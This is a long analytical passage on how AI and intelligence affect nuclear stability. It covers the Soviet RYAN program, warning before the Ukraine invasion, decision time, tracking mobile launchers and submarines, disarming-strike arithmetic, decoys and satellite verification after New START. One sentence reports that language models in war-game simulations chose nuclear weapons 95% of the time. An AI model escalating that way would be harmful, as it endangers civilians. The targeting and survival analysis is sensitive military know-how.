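The KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to judge American intentions by computer. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review that the US government partly declassified in 2015, describes the attempt. The program, known as RYAN or VRYAN from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack, used statistical weighting rather than machine learning, but its purpose was close to that of a modern predictive tool.

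A Soviet computer program measured Soviet power as a percentage of American power. About 200 KGB employees fed it data, and it combined 40,000 weighted items, reportedly covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 percent, though they would have preferred 70, and they set the critical threshold at 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

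The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and the program calculated how near that point was. It did not measure American intentions, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could look like a growing threat from Washington. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the numbers impressed Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

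RYAN also involved people watching for signs of an attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) listed signs ranging from military movements to civil defence. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, published translated files of the Stasi, the East German security service, which show that the list grew to 292 indicators, some of them about the White House car park. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more, in what he called a "vicious circle".

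Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, shows how real observations could feed such a system. Six weeks after the false alarm that Petrov dismissed, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons using a new message format. During the larger series of exercises around it, 16,000 American troops had flown to Europe in radio silence. The KGB's catalogue, as Schaefer and colleagues note, included large troop transfers and major changes in communications, and a perfect detector of unusual activity would have flagged both.

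Accounts differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were. A review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to get the review released, took it as evidence that the war scare was real.

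Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc and reaches the opposite conclusion. He finds no sign that policymakers there thought Able Archer was cover for an attack, or that they considered striking first. The story of a near-war depends largely on Gordievsky's account. As early as July 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. RYAN was still a research project during Able Archer. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN were still to come, and its list of indicators was not final until 1986.

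Miles has the stronger case about November 1983 because he draws on documents from the side whose fears are in question. But important Soviet files remain closed, and the American reviewers had never claimed to know how far the model influenced the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership. They found no military plans tied to the model. Soviet anxiety over the wider period is much better established, and RYAN may well have added to it. People inside the project saw the risk. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer complained to Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, about the problem of "not getting deceived" by indicators.

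The United States also had trouble reading Soviet intentions. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, analysts stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected to this certainty and wanted analysts to set out a few possible explanations, estimate how likely each was, and say how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Washington would lose little by being careful if it wrongly believed that Moscow was afraid, but dismissing a real fear might lead it to stage exercises that made war more likely. The board's advice is good even if Miles is right about 1983, and a decision-support system that reports only its most probable answer would leave out the alternatives and the harm of wrongly rejecting them.

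Modern software could have helped with another failure. From 1982 the FBI noticed that Soviet spies were trying harder to learn American war plans and that Czechoslovak spies were becoming more aggressive, but this information never reached the analysts judging the war scare. Data-fusion tools can bring such scattered reports together, although someone still has to decide whether they show plans to attack or fear of being attacked.

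### The invasion that Washington saw coming

In 2021 and 2022, American and British intelligence correctly judged that Russia would invade Ukraine, but this did not prevent the invasion. The Guardian reconstructed the episode from more than 100 interviews in an account that the Taipei Times (2026) reprinted. By November 2021, American agencies had been picking up signs of a possible invasion for weeks, according to Censor.NET's summary, *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*. President Joe Biden then sent CIA director William Burns to warn Vladimir Putin.

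The United States and Britain also warned their allies and Ukraine. Many European governments remained sceptical, as did Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. NDTV reports that many European officials refused to believe a full-scale war could happen in Europe in the 21st century. By mid-February 2022 the American and British embassies had left Kyiv, but Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reports that the French and German leaders were still travelling to Moscow, believing they could dissuade Putin. The build-up of Russian troops was public knowledge by then, but governments disagreed about what he meant to do with them.

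razomua.media's *The Guardian and the CIA* cites a CIA assessment that Putin had made his decision in the first half of 2020 and that few people outside the military knew the details. If that is correct, a program watching Russian bases in autumn 2021 would have detected the decision more than a year after he made it. Burns's visit told Putin that Washington knew of his plans, but it did not remove his reasons for them.

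Putin might have changed his mind if he had known how hard Ukraine would fight. But the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, also misjudged this and expected a quick Russian victory, as Moscow evidently did. Fearon's theory says that agreement about the likely winner should make a settlement easier to find, but in this case Moscow and the Western agencies had both underestimated Ukraine. Counting Russian and Ukrainian equipment more accurately could have made the error worse, since Russia had far more of it.

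This is only one case, and it tests the value of information rather than of AI. Wars prevented by a timely warning are harder to identify, because the would-be attacker can deny having planned one. Still, Washington had detailed, largely correct intelligence and shared it with those who needed it. This is close to what supporters hope AI will provide, but it did not prevent the war.

### Who gets the time that software saves

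In an emergency, leaders have only the time left after their staff detect and analyse a threat and set aside time to send orders. Faster analysis should leave them more time, as Messmer hopes, but the gain is small compared with the time an opponent's weapons can take away. In November 1979, American officers took about six minutes to dismiss a false warning of attack. Software working twice as fast would have saved about three minutes.

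The Soviet Union lost far more warning time at the end of 1983. New radars and satellites had given it about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Then NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials calculated that these could strike Moscow with about 8 minutes' warning. This belief cancelled the benefit of years of work on early warning, but it was mistaken. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that Soviet officials had overestimated the missile's range, which was 1,800 kilometres rather than 2,500, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

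Moscow also shortened its own procedures as its fear of a surprise attack grew. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could fire within 20 minutes. In 1981 the Soviet Union's allies signed an agreement that let Moscow send their forces to war without consulting them first. These changes made a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but they left less time to discover a mistake.

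Singer expects something similar from hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. He estimates they could cut a leader's decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. Radar confirmation would come late, so leaders might have only satellite data for much of the missile's flight.

Intelligence can give leaders much more time to decide when it arrives before the emergency. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba while crews were still preparing the sites. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had almost a week to argue in private before he announced the discovery. Singer observes that many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days and that Kennedy's team later dropped them. Software that found such preparations a few days sooner would help leaders decide carefully, and would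 help more than saving three minutes during an attack.

In conventional war, commanders have strong reasons to use any saved time to act faster, because pausing to reconsider could mean losing the target. During the 2026 Iran war, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find and destroy them. Both sides used AI for tracking and targeting, and one military analysis that Singer cites called the cycle a "90-second war". Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the conflict did not show how a nuclear-armed state would react to attacks at that pace.

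Singer sees little demand for such speed in nuclear forces, whose targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. If AI leaves leaders less time to make nuclear decisions, it will probably do so through its use in conventional war.

According to SIPRI, nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. So an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite, meant to help in a conventional battle, could look like the start of an attack on the victim's nuclear forces. If the battle was also moving faster than before, leaders would have less time to find out what the attack was for, and automation bias could make them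 slower to question a machine's interpretation.

SIPRI concludes that non-nuclear AI "may compress" the time for decisions, but it bases this on reasoning and examples and has not measured the effect. War games played by language models don't provide that measurement either. Singer reports that models in King's College London simulations turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but even those simulations tested general-purpose systems in the role of leaders rather than narrow military AI.

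The danger also varies by country. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, and one leader in each country can order their use. SIPRI recommends requiring several people to approve each critical step before nuclear use, which would give them a chance to catch errors made by software or by each other. China and India typically store their warheads away from the launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to fire even if their software reported an attack quickly.

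## Tracking mobile missiles and submarines

Intelligence that reassures a government about its rival's nuclear missiles can frighten the rival, because the same knowledge could guide a strike on the missiles. Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on heavy trucks that move between hiding places, and several states put missiles on submarines. If software can find these weapons, the states that own them lose some second-strike capability.

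### From finding a launcher to destroying it

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps.

1. Find it. Satellites, drones and radio receivers search the areas where launchers operate.
2. Identify it. An analyst or a classifier has to tell the launcher apart from a fuel tanker, a crane or a decoy.
3. Keep track of it. Crews move at night or under cloud, and stop in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting.
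4. Pass on the location. The position has to reach a missile or aircraft that is able to attack.
5. Strike before it moves. The weapon has to arrive while the position is still roughly right.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes American efforts to track mobile missiles during the Cold War. In 1985, the year Moscow deployed the truck-mounted SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to develop the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of Soviet mobile missiles. An SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. It travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, who might talk to each other by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but a decoded message might reveal the exact launch site. How often this worked is uncertain. The official history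 of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has two pages on the agency's part in the hunt, but censors blacked out all of it.

The delay in striking a mobile launcher was as much of a problem as detecting it. In 1988 a US Air Force analysis found a way to give ten missiles new targets in under 12 minutes, but a missile then takes up to half an hour to fly between continents. In half an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a 20-kilometre radius, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After 15 minutes the area is a quarter of that size. Roads and rough ground limit where the launcher can go, but an attacker who knew only its approximate position would still have to hit a large area with several nuclear warheads.

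Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could sort intelligence faster and so shrink the area to search, and the area to bomb, by orders of magnitude. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a classifier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz is more doubtful about tracking and striking the launchers. The attacker would have to track every launcher in a large country at once, and the launchers would keep moving while the attacker sent data to the weapons and the weapons travelled to their targets.

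If each of the five steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time. Perfect recognition software would raise that only to 92%, since the other four steps would fail as often as before.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has *n* launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) survive. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ. The table uses *p* = 0.9.

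| | 12 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that survive | 1.2 | 10 |
| Chance that none survives, if fates are independent | 28% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| Chance that none survives, if one failure can affect all | 80% | 33% |

An attacker capable of destroying an entire small force more than a quarter of the time would almost never destroy an entire large one. To have a 90% chance of destroying all the launchers in a force of 100, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

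Independence is a strong assumption, because a broken code could expose every launcher, and a good decoy or a jammed satellite could save most of them. In the last row, the tracking system works nine times in ten, and the attacker then destroys each launcher with a probability of 99%. When the system fails, it fails everywhere, and that probability drops to 9%. Each launcher still has a 90% chance of being destroyed overall, so the average number of survivors is unchanged. But the larger force now has a one-in-three chance of losing every launcher. The attacker also has a one-in-ten chance of leaving about 91 launchers intact, and may not know beforehand whether the system has failed.

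Experts disagree about how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack (Press, 2023, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*). Optimists think a small chance of terrible retaliation deters most attackers. They might consider the state with 12 independent launchers safe, because it has a 72% chance of keeping at least one. Pessimists want retaliation to be assured, so that it deters even a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists about their own forces. A tracking tool can therefore alarm a government long before it is good enough to tempt an attacker.

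### What launcher hunts have achieved

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missile launchers without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Long and Green think this proves much less about the safety of mobile missiles than analysts often claim. Before the war, the coalition had hardly studied where Scuds operated, and the crews used landlines and couriers, which left little to intercept. A Scud is also less than half the weight of an SS-25, and the coalition was hunting with aircraft rather than fast nuclear missiles.

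Israel had much more success against Iran in June 2025, after years of preparation that included smuggling attack drones into the country. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force.

Reports disagree about how many of Iran's missile launchers were destroyed in the 2026 war. By 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, Israel's military chief said that strikes had destroyed about two-thirds of them (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a week of heavy bombing had barely changed the number of launchers. In April, American intelligence estimated that about half were still intact, though Ynet's *US intelligence* notes that the figure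 may include some buried under rubble. Two sources told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KQ2, that Iranian crews were hard to track because they moved after firing.

A month after the ceasefire, American agencies estimated that Iran still fielded about 70% of its mobile launchers, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon had too few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so in many places it sealed tunnel entrances rather than destroying what was inside. Iran regained access to most of the sites. The American commander in the region called such reports "not accurate" but gave no number. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, estimates that Iran lost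 about half its launchers.

Even the highest of these estimates is far from a disarming strike. If each launcher has an independent two-thirds chance of being destroyed, a force of 12 will lose all of them less than 1% of the time. The attackers in Iran also had weeks to work and lost very few aircraft. Nuclear warheads would destroy more launchers per attempt, but they would not help the attacker find them. Even after the strikes, the attackers in Iran could not agree on what they had hit, whereas a president planning a nuclear first strike would need to know the result in advance.

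### Lieber and Press on the new vulnerability

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), which summarises a longer article, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming much easier to destroy. States have protected their weapons by keeping them in hardened silos and bunkers, hiding them, and having many of them. In their view, all three protections are weakening. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and Lieber and Press put the figure today at about 90%. Radar satellites, drones and faster data processing are making weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer targets.

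AI mainly affects whether states can protect their nuclear weapons by hiding them. Silos have become vulnerable mostly because missile guidance has improved, and an attacker doesn't need an AI classifier to find a silo that is visible in commercial satellite images. But a state that can't rely on its silos depends more on its mobile missiles, so AI's effect on hiding matters more when silos are vulnerable.

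Lieber and Press conclude that disarmament can make a nuclear force more vulnerable. If each launcher has a 90% chance of being destroyed, a treaty that cut a force from 100 launchers to 12 would raise its chance of total loss from almost zero to 28%. Equal cuts used to offset this risk because they also removed warheads that an attacker would need. But Press points out that conventional weapons, which nuclear treaties do not limit, can increasingly hit the same targets.

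China's arsenal might be vulnerable in this way. CSIS calculates that an American first strike would destroy all of its current silos. Fewer of its mobile missiles would survive in peacetime than on high alert, when at most 22 launchers would survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total. These estimates depend on assumed chances of detecting each launcher, which outsiders can't measure. CSIS also warns against trying to exploit the advantage, because the United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia and would still risk losing cities.

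Other researchers think hiding is easier than this suggests. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald modelled the use of radar satellites against mobile launchers. He estimated that a working system would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars assume crews will operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in routine would keep the missiles safe. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that a proposed American radar system could track Chinese launchers continuously, but thought their survival was not guaranteed against a nuclear arsenal as large as America's.

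The cost MacDonald estimates could fall. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build for the country that leads in AI. His forecast is about general-purpose AI that does the work of engineers, not narrow tools. But it suggests that cost is weaker protection for mobile missiles than the countermeasures MacDonald describes, because a net over a road will remain cheap even if the price of satellites falls.

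### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than missile trucks because seawater blocks radar and almost all light. Searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided without noticing each other. A single submarine that escapes can carry enough warheads to make a first strike pointless.

The United States nevertheless had great success tracking early Soviet missile submarines. Temperature and pressure create a layer of deep water in which sound can travel hundreds of miles, and the US Navy put microphones on the seabed to exploit it. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so their submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. The microphones showed roughly where the submarines were, and American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. Long and Green report that in 1970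 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times. According to Press, the Americans were at times trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed longer-range missiles that its submarines could fire from protected waters close to home. Those waters were too shallow to have the deep layer that carries sound over long distances. The Americans responded with ships that towed long lines of microphones, and with sensors they could quickly lay near Soviet bases. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, still felt sure he could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet submarines at short notice, though no war tested that belief.

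AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances and wave patterns on the surface, but it cannot supply the sensors needed to detect them. Horowitz stresses that underwater drones have limited power and that radio signals barely travel through seawater, so a drone that detects a submarine may be unable to report it in time. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take a very large number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics. The navy being tracked can also play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

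Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press offer no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines are vulnerable. In a letter published by the American Physical Society (APS), Lieber and Press answer that new submarines will have to evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years as well as those of today. Their answer is a reason for caution but does not identify a sensor that would work. Still, submarines are vulnerable to advances in detection because they take years to build and serve for decades. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up detection research, a navy could not replace its boats fast enough to keep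 up.

Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because their owner may not know that a rival has learned to track them. China is the most exposed to this risk because it keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at any time, and CSIS describes them as far noisier than American or Russian ones. With only one submarine at sea, the chance of losing the whole patrol force is *p*, the chance of losing that submarine.

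### Decoys and the limits of more data

In October 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the surface of the earth, but Iranian crews were still hiding launchers in 2026. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that such predictions keep failing for reasons that faster computers cannot remove. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains two of these reasons.

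Some data is false, and collecting more data does not show analysts which data to ignore. They need a theory for that, and an enemy can exploit the theory. Data also becomes harder to combine as it accumulates. If each of 40 sightings could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and each new sighting doubles that number.

Lin adds that this difficulty is certain only in the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and software can often find an approximate answer quickly. That might be good enough for a conventional battle, but it is less useful for a disarming strike, because it could leave the enemy a few missiles to retaliate with, which a missile defence would then have to stop.

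Geist also thinks AI will help the side that hides. A state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, and can test its tricks against its own copy of an attacker's software. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, says the "fog-of-war machines" Geist imagines would combine deepfakes with false signals and radar deception. Press replies that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve as it gets more examples. He adds that even those who doubt AI's power to find hidden forces concede that it will make nuclear commanders less confident of their safety. The two arguments are compatible, since Geist may be right that a disarming strike will remain a terrible gamble while governments still fear that someone will attempt it.

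The Danish armed forces tested some of these methods in June 2026, using satellites from ICEYE, a company that sells synthetic aperture radar imagery and the software to interpret it. This kind of radar works at night and through cloud, and is also used to monitor treaties. It responds to a target's material and internal structure, so something that looks like a tank to the eye may look different on radar. The Danes therefore included metal decoys built to reflect radar as the real equipment does. ICEYE says in *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* that it can distinguish targets from decoys if it has good images from several angles and software trained on enough examples. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion and gives no detection rates, so its account doesn't show how many decoys worked. The exercise gave the Danes data for improving their camouflage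 and gave ICEYE data for improving its classifier.

Decoys are especially troublesome for an attacker that has to destroy every launcher. It cannot risk dismissing a real one, so it must set its classifier to label doubtful cases as launchers. Suppose there are 12 launchers and 120 decoys, and at that setting the software labels all the launchers and 30% of the decoys as launchers. The attacker now has 48 targets, four times the number of real launchers.

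Decoys strengthen deterrence, but they also make AI less useful for reassuring rivals. A state that protects its missiles with fake launchers and fake radio traffic makes it harder for a nervous neighbour to see that it is not preparing to attack.

### What a frightened state may do

A government that thinks its rival can find its missiles has several ways to respond, and most of them carry risks of their own.

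| Response | How it protects the state | How it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Delegated authority | Local commanders can fire if the leaders are dead or out of contact | An officer could fire by mistake or without good reason |
| More launchers and warheads | More of them survive an attack | Rivals may build more in turn |
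| Early dispersal | Launchers leave their known bases in time | The move can look like preparation for an attack |
| Earlier use | The state fires its weapons before it loses them | It starts the nuclear war it feared |

Analysts call the last of these pressures "use or lose", and China's new silos create this kind of incentive. CSIS finds that the silos would add little to China's ability to retaliate unless it launches their missiles before an attack arrives, and China has only three early-warning satellites. Building silos to protect its missiles may therefore push China towards launch on warning, with few sensors to check whether an alarm is real.

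North Korea may respond to the Iran war in several of these ways at once. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that it will want more launchers, more decoys and many small bunkers, and may send its missiles into the field earlier in a crisis. The United States spent about a month assembling forces before attacking Iran, so North Korea may treat any American build-up as the start of an attack and be tempted to strike before the build-up is complete. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that Kim Jong Un may lower his threshold for using nuclear weapons. These are informed guesses, because North Korea had not publicly commented on its lessons from the war by March 2026.

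Delegation is less common than the theory might suggest. Long and Green found no evidence that even Pakistan, which faces a much stronger neighbour, had given local commanders this authority. In Britain's limited version, submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

The Soviet Union reportedly built a more elaborate system, called Perimeter. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it could not reach the General Staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. They could send up rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos. Former Soviet officers disagree about how automatic the system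 was and whether it ever entered service.

Perimeter was meant to reduce Soviet leaders' need to fire on an ambiguous warning by assuring them that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. But it left the decision to a few officers with almost no information, and because Moscow kept the system secret, it could not deter Washington.

Some protective measures are much safer. Press recommends a mix of hardened, mobile and sea-based weapons, which an attacker would have to defeat in different ways at the same time. A state with such a force does not have to assume the worst from every ambiguous sign. Such a force is expensive, so the weakest nuclear states are least able to afford it.

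### When conventional and nuclear command systems overlap

A conventional war could create use-or-lose pressure even if nobody planned a disarming strike. Suppose a state begins with 40 launchers that can carry either nuclear or conventional missiles, and its enemy hunts them to stop conventional attacks. If the chance of destroying each launcher is *p* = 0.9, a sudden strike on all 40 would have about a 1.5% chance of destroying them all. Once only 12 are left, that chance is 28%. A classifier that recognises the launcher can't detect which kind of warhead it carries, and the side losing the launchers can't be sure that its enemy cares about the difference.

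When conventional and nuclear forces share command systems or early-warning satellites, a conventional attack on those systems can look like the start of a nuclear one. AI-assisted intelligence would make a headquarters or radio relay easier to find, and destroying one that also carries orders to nuclear forces could cut a government off from part of its deterrent. Horowitz thinks even a rapid conventional defeat need not undermine deterrence, because nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, but he allows that shared command systems complicate this argument. Some officers want closer links. Lin quotes Lieutenant General James Dawkins of the US Air Force calling for "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces".

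Attacks on command systems can also go undetected. According to one account cited by Long and Green, American eavesdroppers once discovered a flaw that would have let the United States block Moscow's orders to its nuclear forces, though the Soviets apparently fixed it later. An intruder today would need lasting access to a rival's network, and Winter-Levy points out that a government that discovered the intrusion could mistake it for the start of a first strike. The intruder also could not safely test the attack on the real network, so it would risk escalation without knowing whether the attack would work.

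Conventional attacks on nuclear forces do not always escalate. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in cargo trucks struck 40 Russian military aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. CSIS cites estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's working strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to use in a follow-up attack.

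## Verifying arms control agreements

Verification means checking whether a state keeps to an arms control agreement. Images that help an attacker find mobile missiles can also show that a rival is complying. If verification works, each side can plan for the arsenal its rival has rather than the largest one it can imagine, so it has less reason to build more weapons.

Treaty monitors have four main jobs. They count weapons, such as missile silos and bombers. They identify them, because a treaty may limit one version of an aircraft but not another that looks almost the same. They watch for changes, such as a crane arriving at a silo. They also look for weapons or factories that a state has not declared, which is hardest because they have no list to check against. Narrow AI can help most with the first three jobs, where analysts know what they are looking for and mainly need help getting through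 the large number of images.

### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. It also gave each side several ways to check on the other.

| What the treaty provided | What it was for |
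|---|---|
| Up to 18 on-site inspections a year | Counting the warheads on a chosen missile, or confirming that a launcher was empty or out of use |
| Data exchanges twice a year | Listing the number, type and location of weapons |
| Notifications | Reporting when a launcher left the factory or moved to another base |
| Flight data from up to five missile launches a year | Showing how each side's missiles performed |
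| A pledge not to interfere with monitoring satellites | Keeping each side's weapons visible to the other |
| A joint commission | Settling disputes and technical questions |

Much of this had stopped years earlier. Inspections ended during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. Both said they would still respect the limits.

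After the suspension, satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation without Russia's help, but not a small one. In January 2025 the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times.

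Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that without inspections, intelligence agencies will replace narrow estimates of Russian forces with wide ranges. Cautious commanders will then ask for more weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals by using warheads from storage, though it thinks an increase of that size is highly unlikely.

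CSIS's *A New Era* notes that the pledge not to interfere with satellites expired with the rest of the treaty. In a crisis, this may be the most important loss. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that analysts could now mistake interference with an early-warning satellite for an attack.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

Three months before the treaty expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025) proposed a replacement that would need no on-site inspectors. Earlier treaties relied partly on "national technical means", each state's own satellites and other intelligence systems, and required the monitored state not to obstruct them. Under Morić and Korda's proposal, which they call "cooperative technical means", the monitored state would also help its rival observe its weapons by satellite. The agreement could be informal to avoid a fight over ratification.

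The United States and Russia would begin by recommitting to New START's limits and to not interfering with each other's satellites. They would also resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons. Without these declarations, a satellite count of 40 launchers would be little evidence of compliance, because there would be no declared number to compare it with.

To check missile silos, the inspecting side would choose one and name a time window, and the host would open its door while a satellite passed overhead. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres can already show the inside of an open silo, but may not show whether it holds a missile. In one image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five round shapes were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites produce sharper images. In 2019 President Donald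 Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, from which outside analysts worked out that American satellites could resolve 10 centimetres or better. The host could make the check easier by painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour or putting a radar reflector in each empty silo.

A state might try to load a missile between satellite passes. A report from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading a large Russian missile took about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than that. Simulations that Morić and Korda cite suggest that commercial satellites alone could pass that often. The state could still claim that a loading operation was maintenance, though an unusual amount of maintenance would look suspicious over time.

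The host country would paint a code large enough to read from orbit on each bomber and mobile launcher. Synthetic aperture radar would monitor the air bases in all weather, and an AI classifier would find the aircraft and count them by type. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes. Launcher crews could remove or cover their markings before going on patrol, so the codes would help count launchers at base but not track them on patrol.

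Satellite monitoring might improve on New START inspections in one respect, because a satellite can photograph a base without giving the host time to move its launchers. Under New START, the host had an hour to lock down a base after inspectors announced they would visit it, and Russia often used that time to drive its mobile launchers out. Painted codes have a different weakness, since a cheating state could put the same code on two launchers and never show them together. Monitors could guard against that by asking to see all the launchers at once.

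Warheads are harder to count because they sit under the missile's nose cone. The host country could remove the cone so a satellite could photograph them, or both sides could agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. New START used a similar rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead however many it carried.

Morić and Korda also want to watch warhead storage sites by comparing radar images taken on different days. A radar satellite records the phase of the returning signal, which depends on the distance to the ground. If the ground has not moved, the phase pattern stays nearly the same. A truck that crosses soft ground disturbs the pattern, so its tracks can appear even if no satellite imaged the truck. In one demonstration, this method revealed military vehicle tracks in fields near a base at Yelnya in Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.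 Another, at an electrical substation in Canada, showed that compacted sand records tracks especially well. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads of storage sites with sand, or laying metal chains across them, and having software alert analysts to unexpected traffic.

They accept that their system would at first be less likely than inspections to detect cheating, but they expect it to catch a build-up large enough to change the military balance. American experience after 2023 supports that expectation. They also expect the system to get better as analysts learn each site's routine, but this is a forecast, and it depends on the host continuing to open doors and expose missiles for years.

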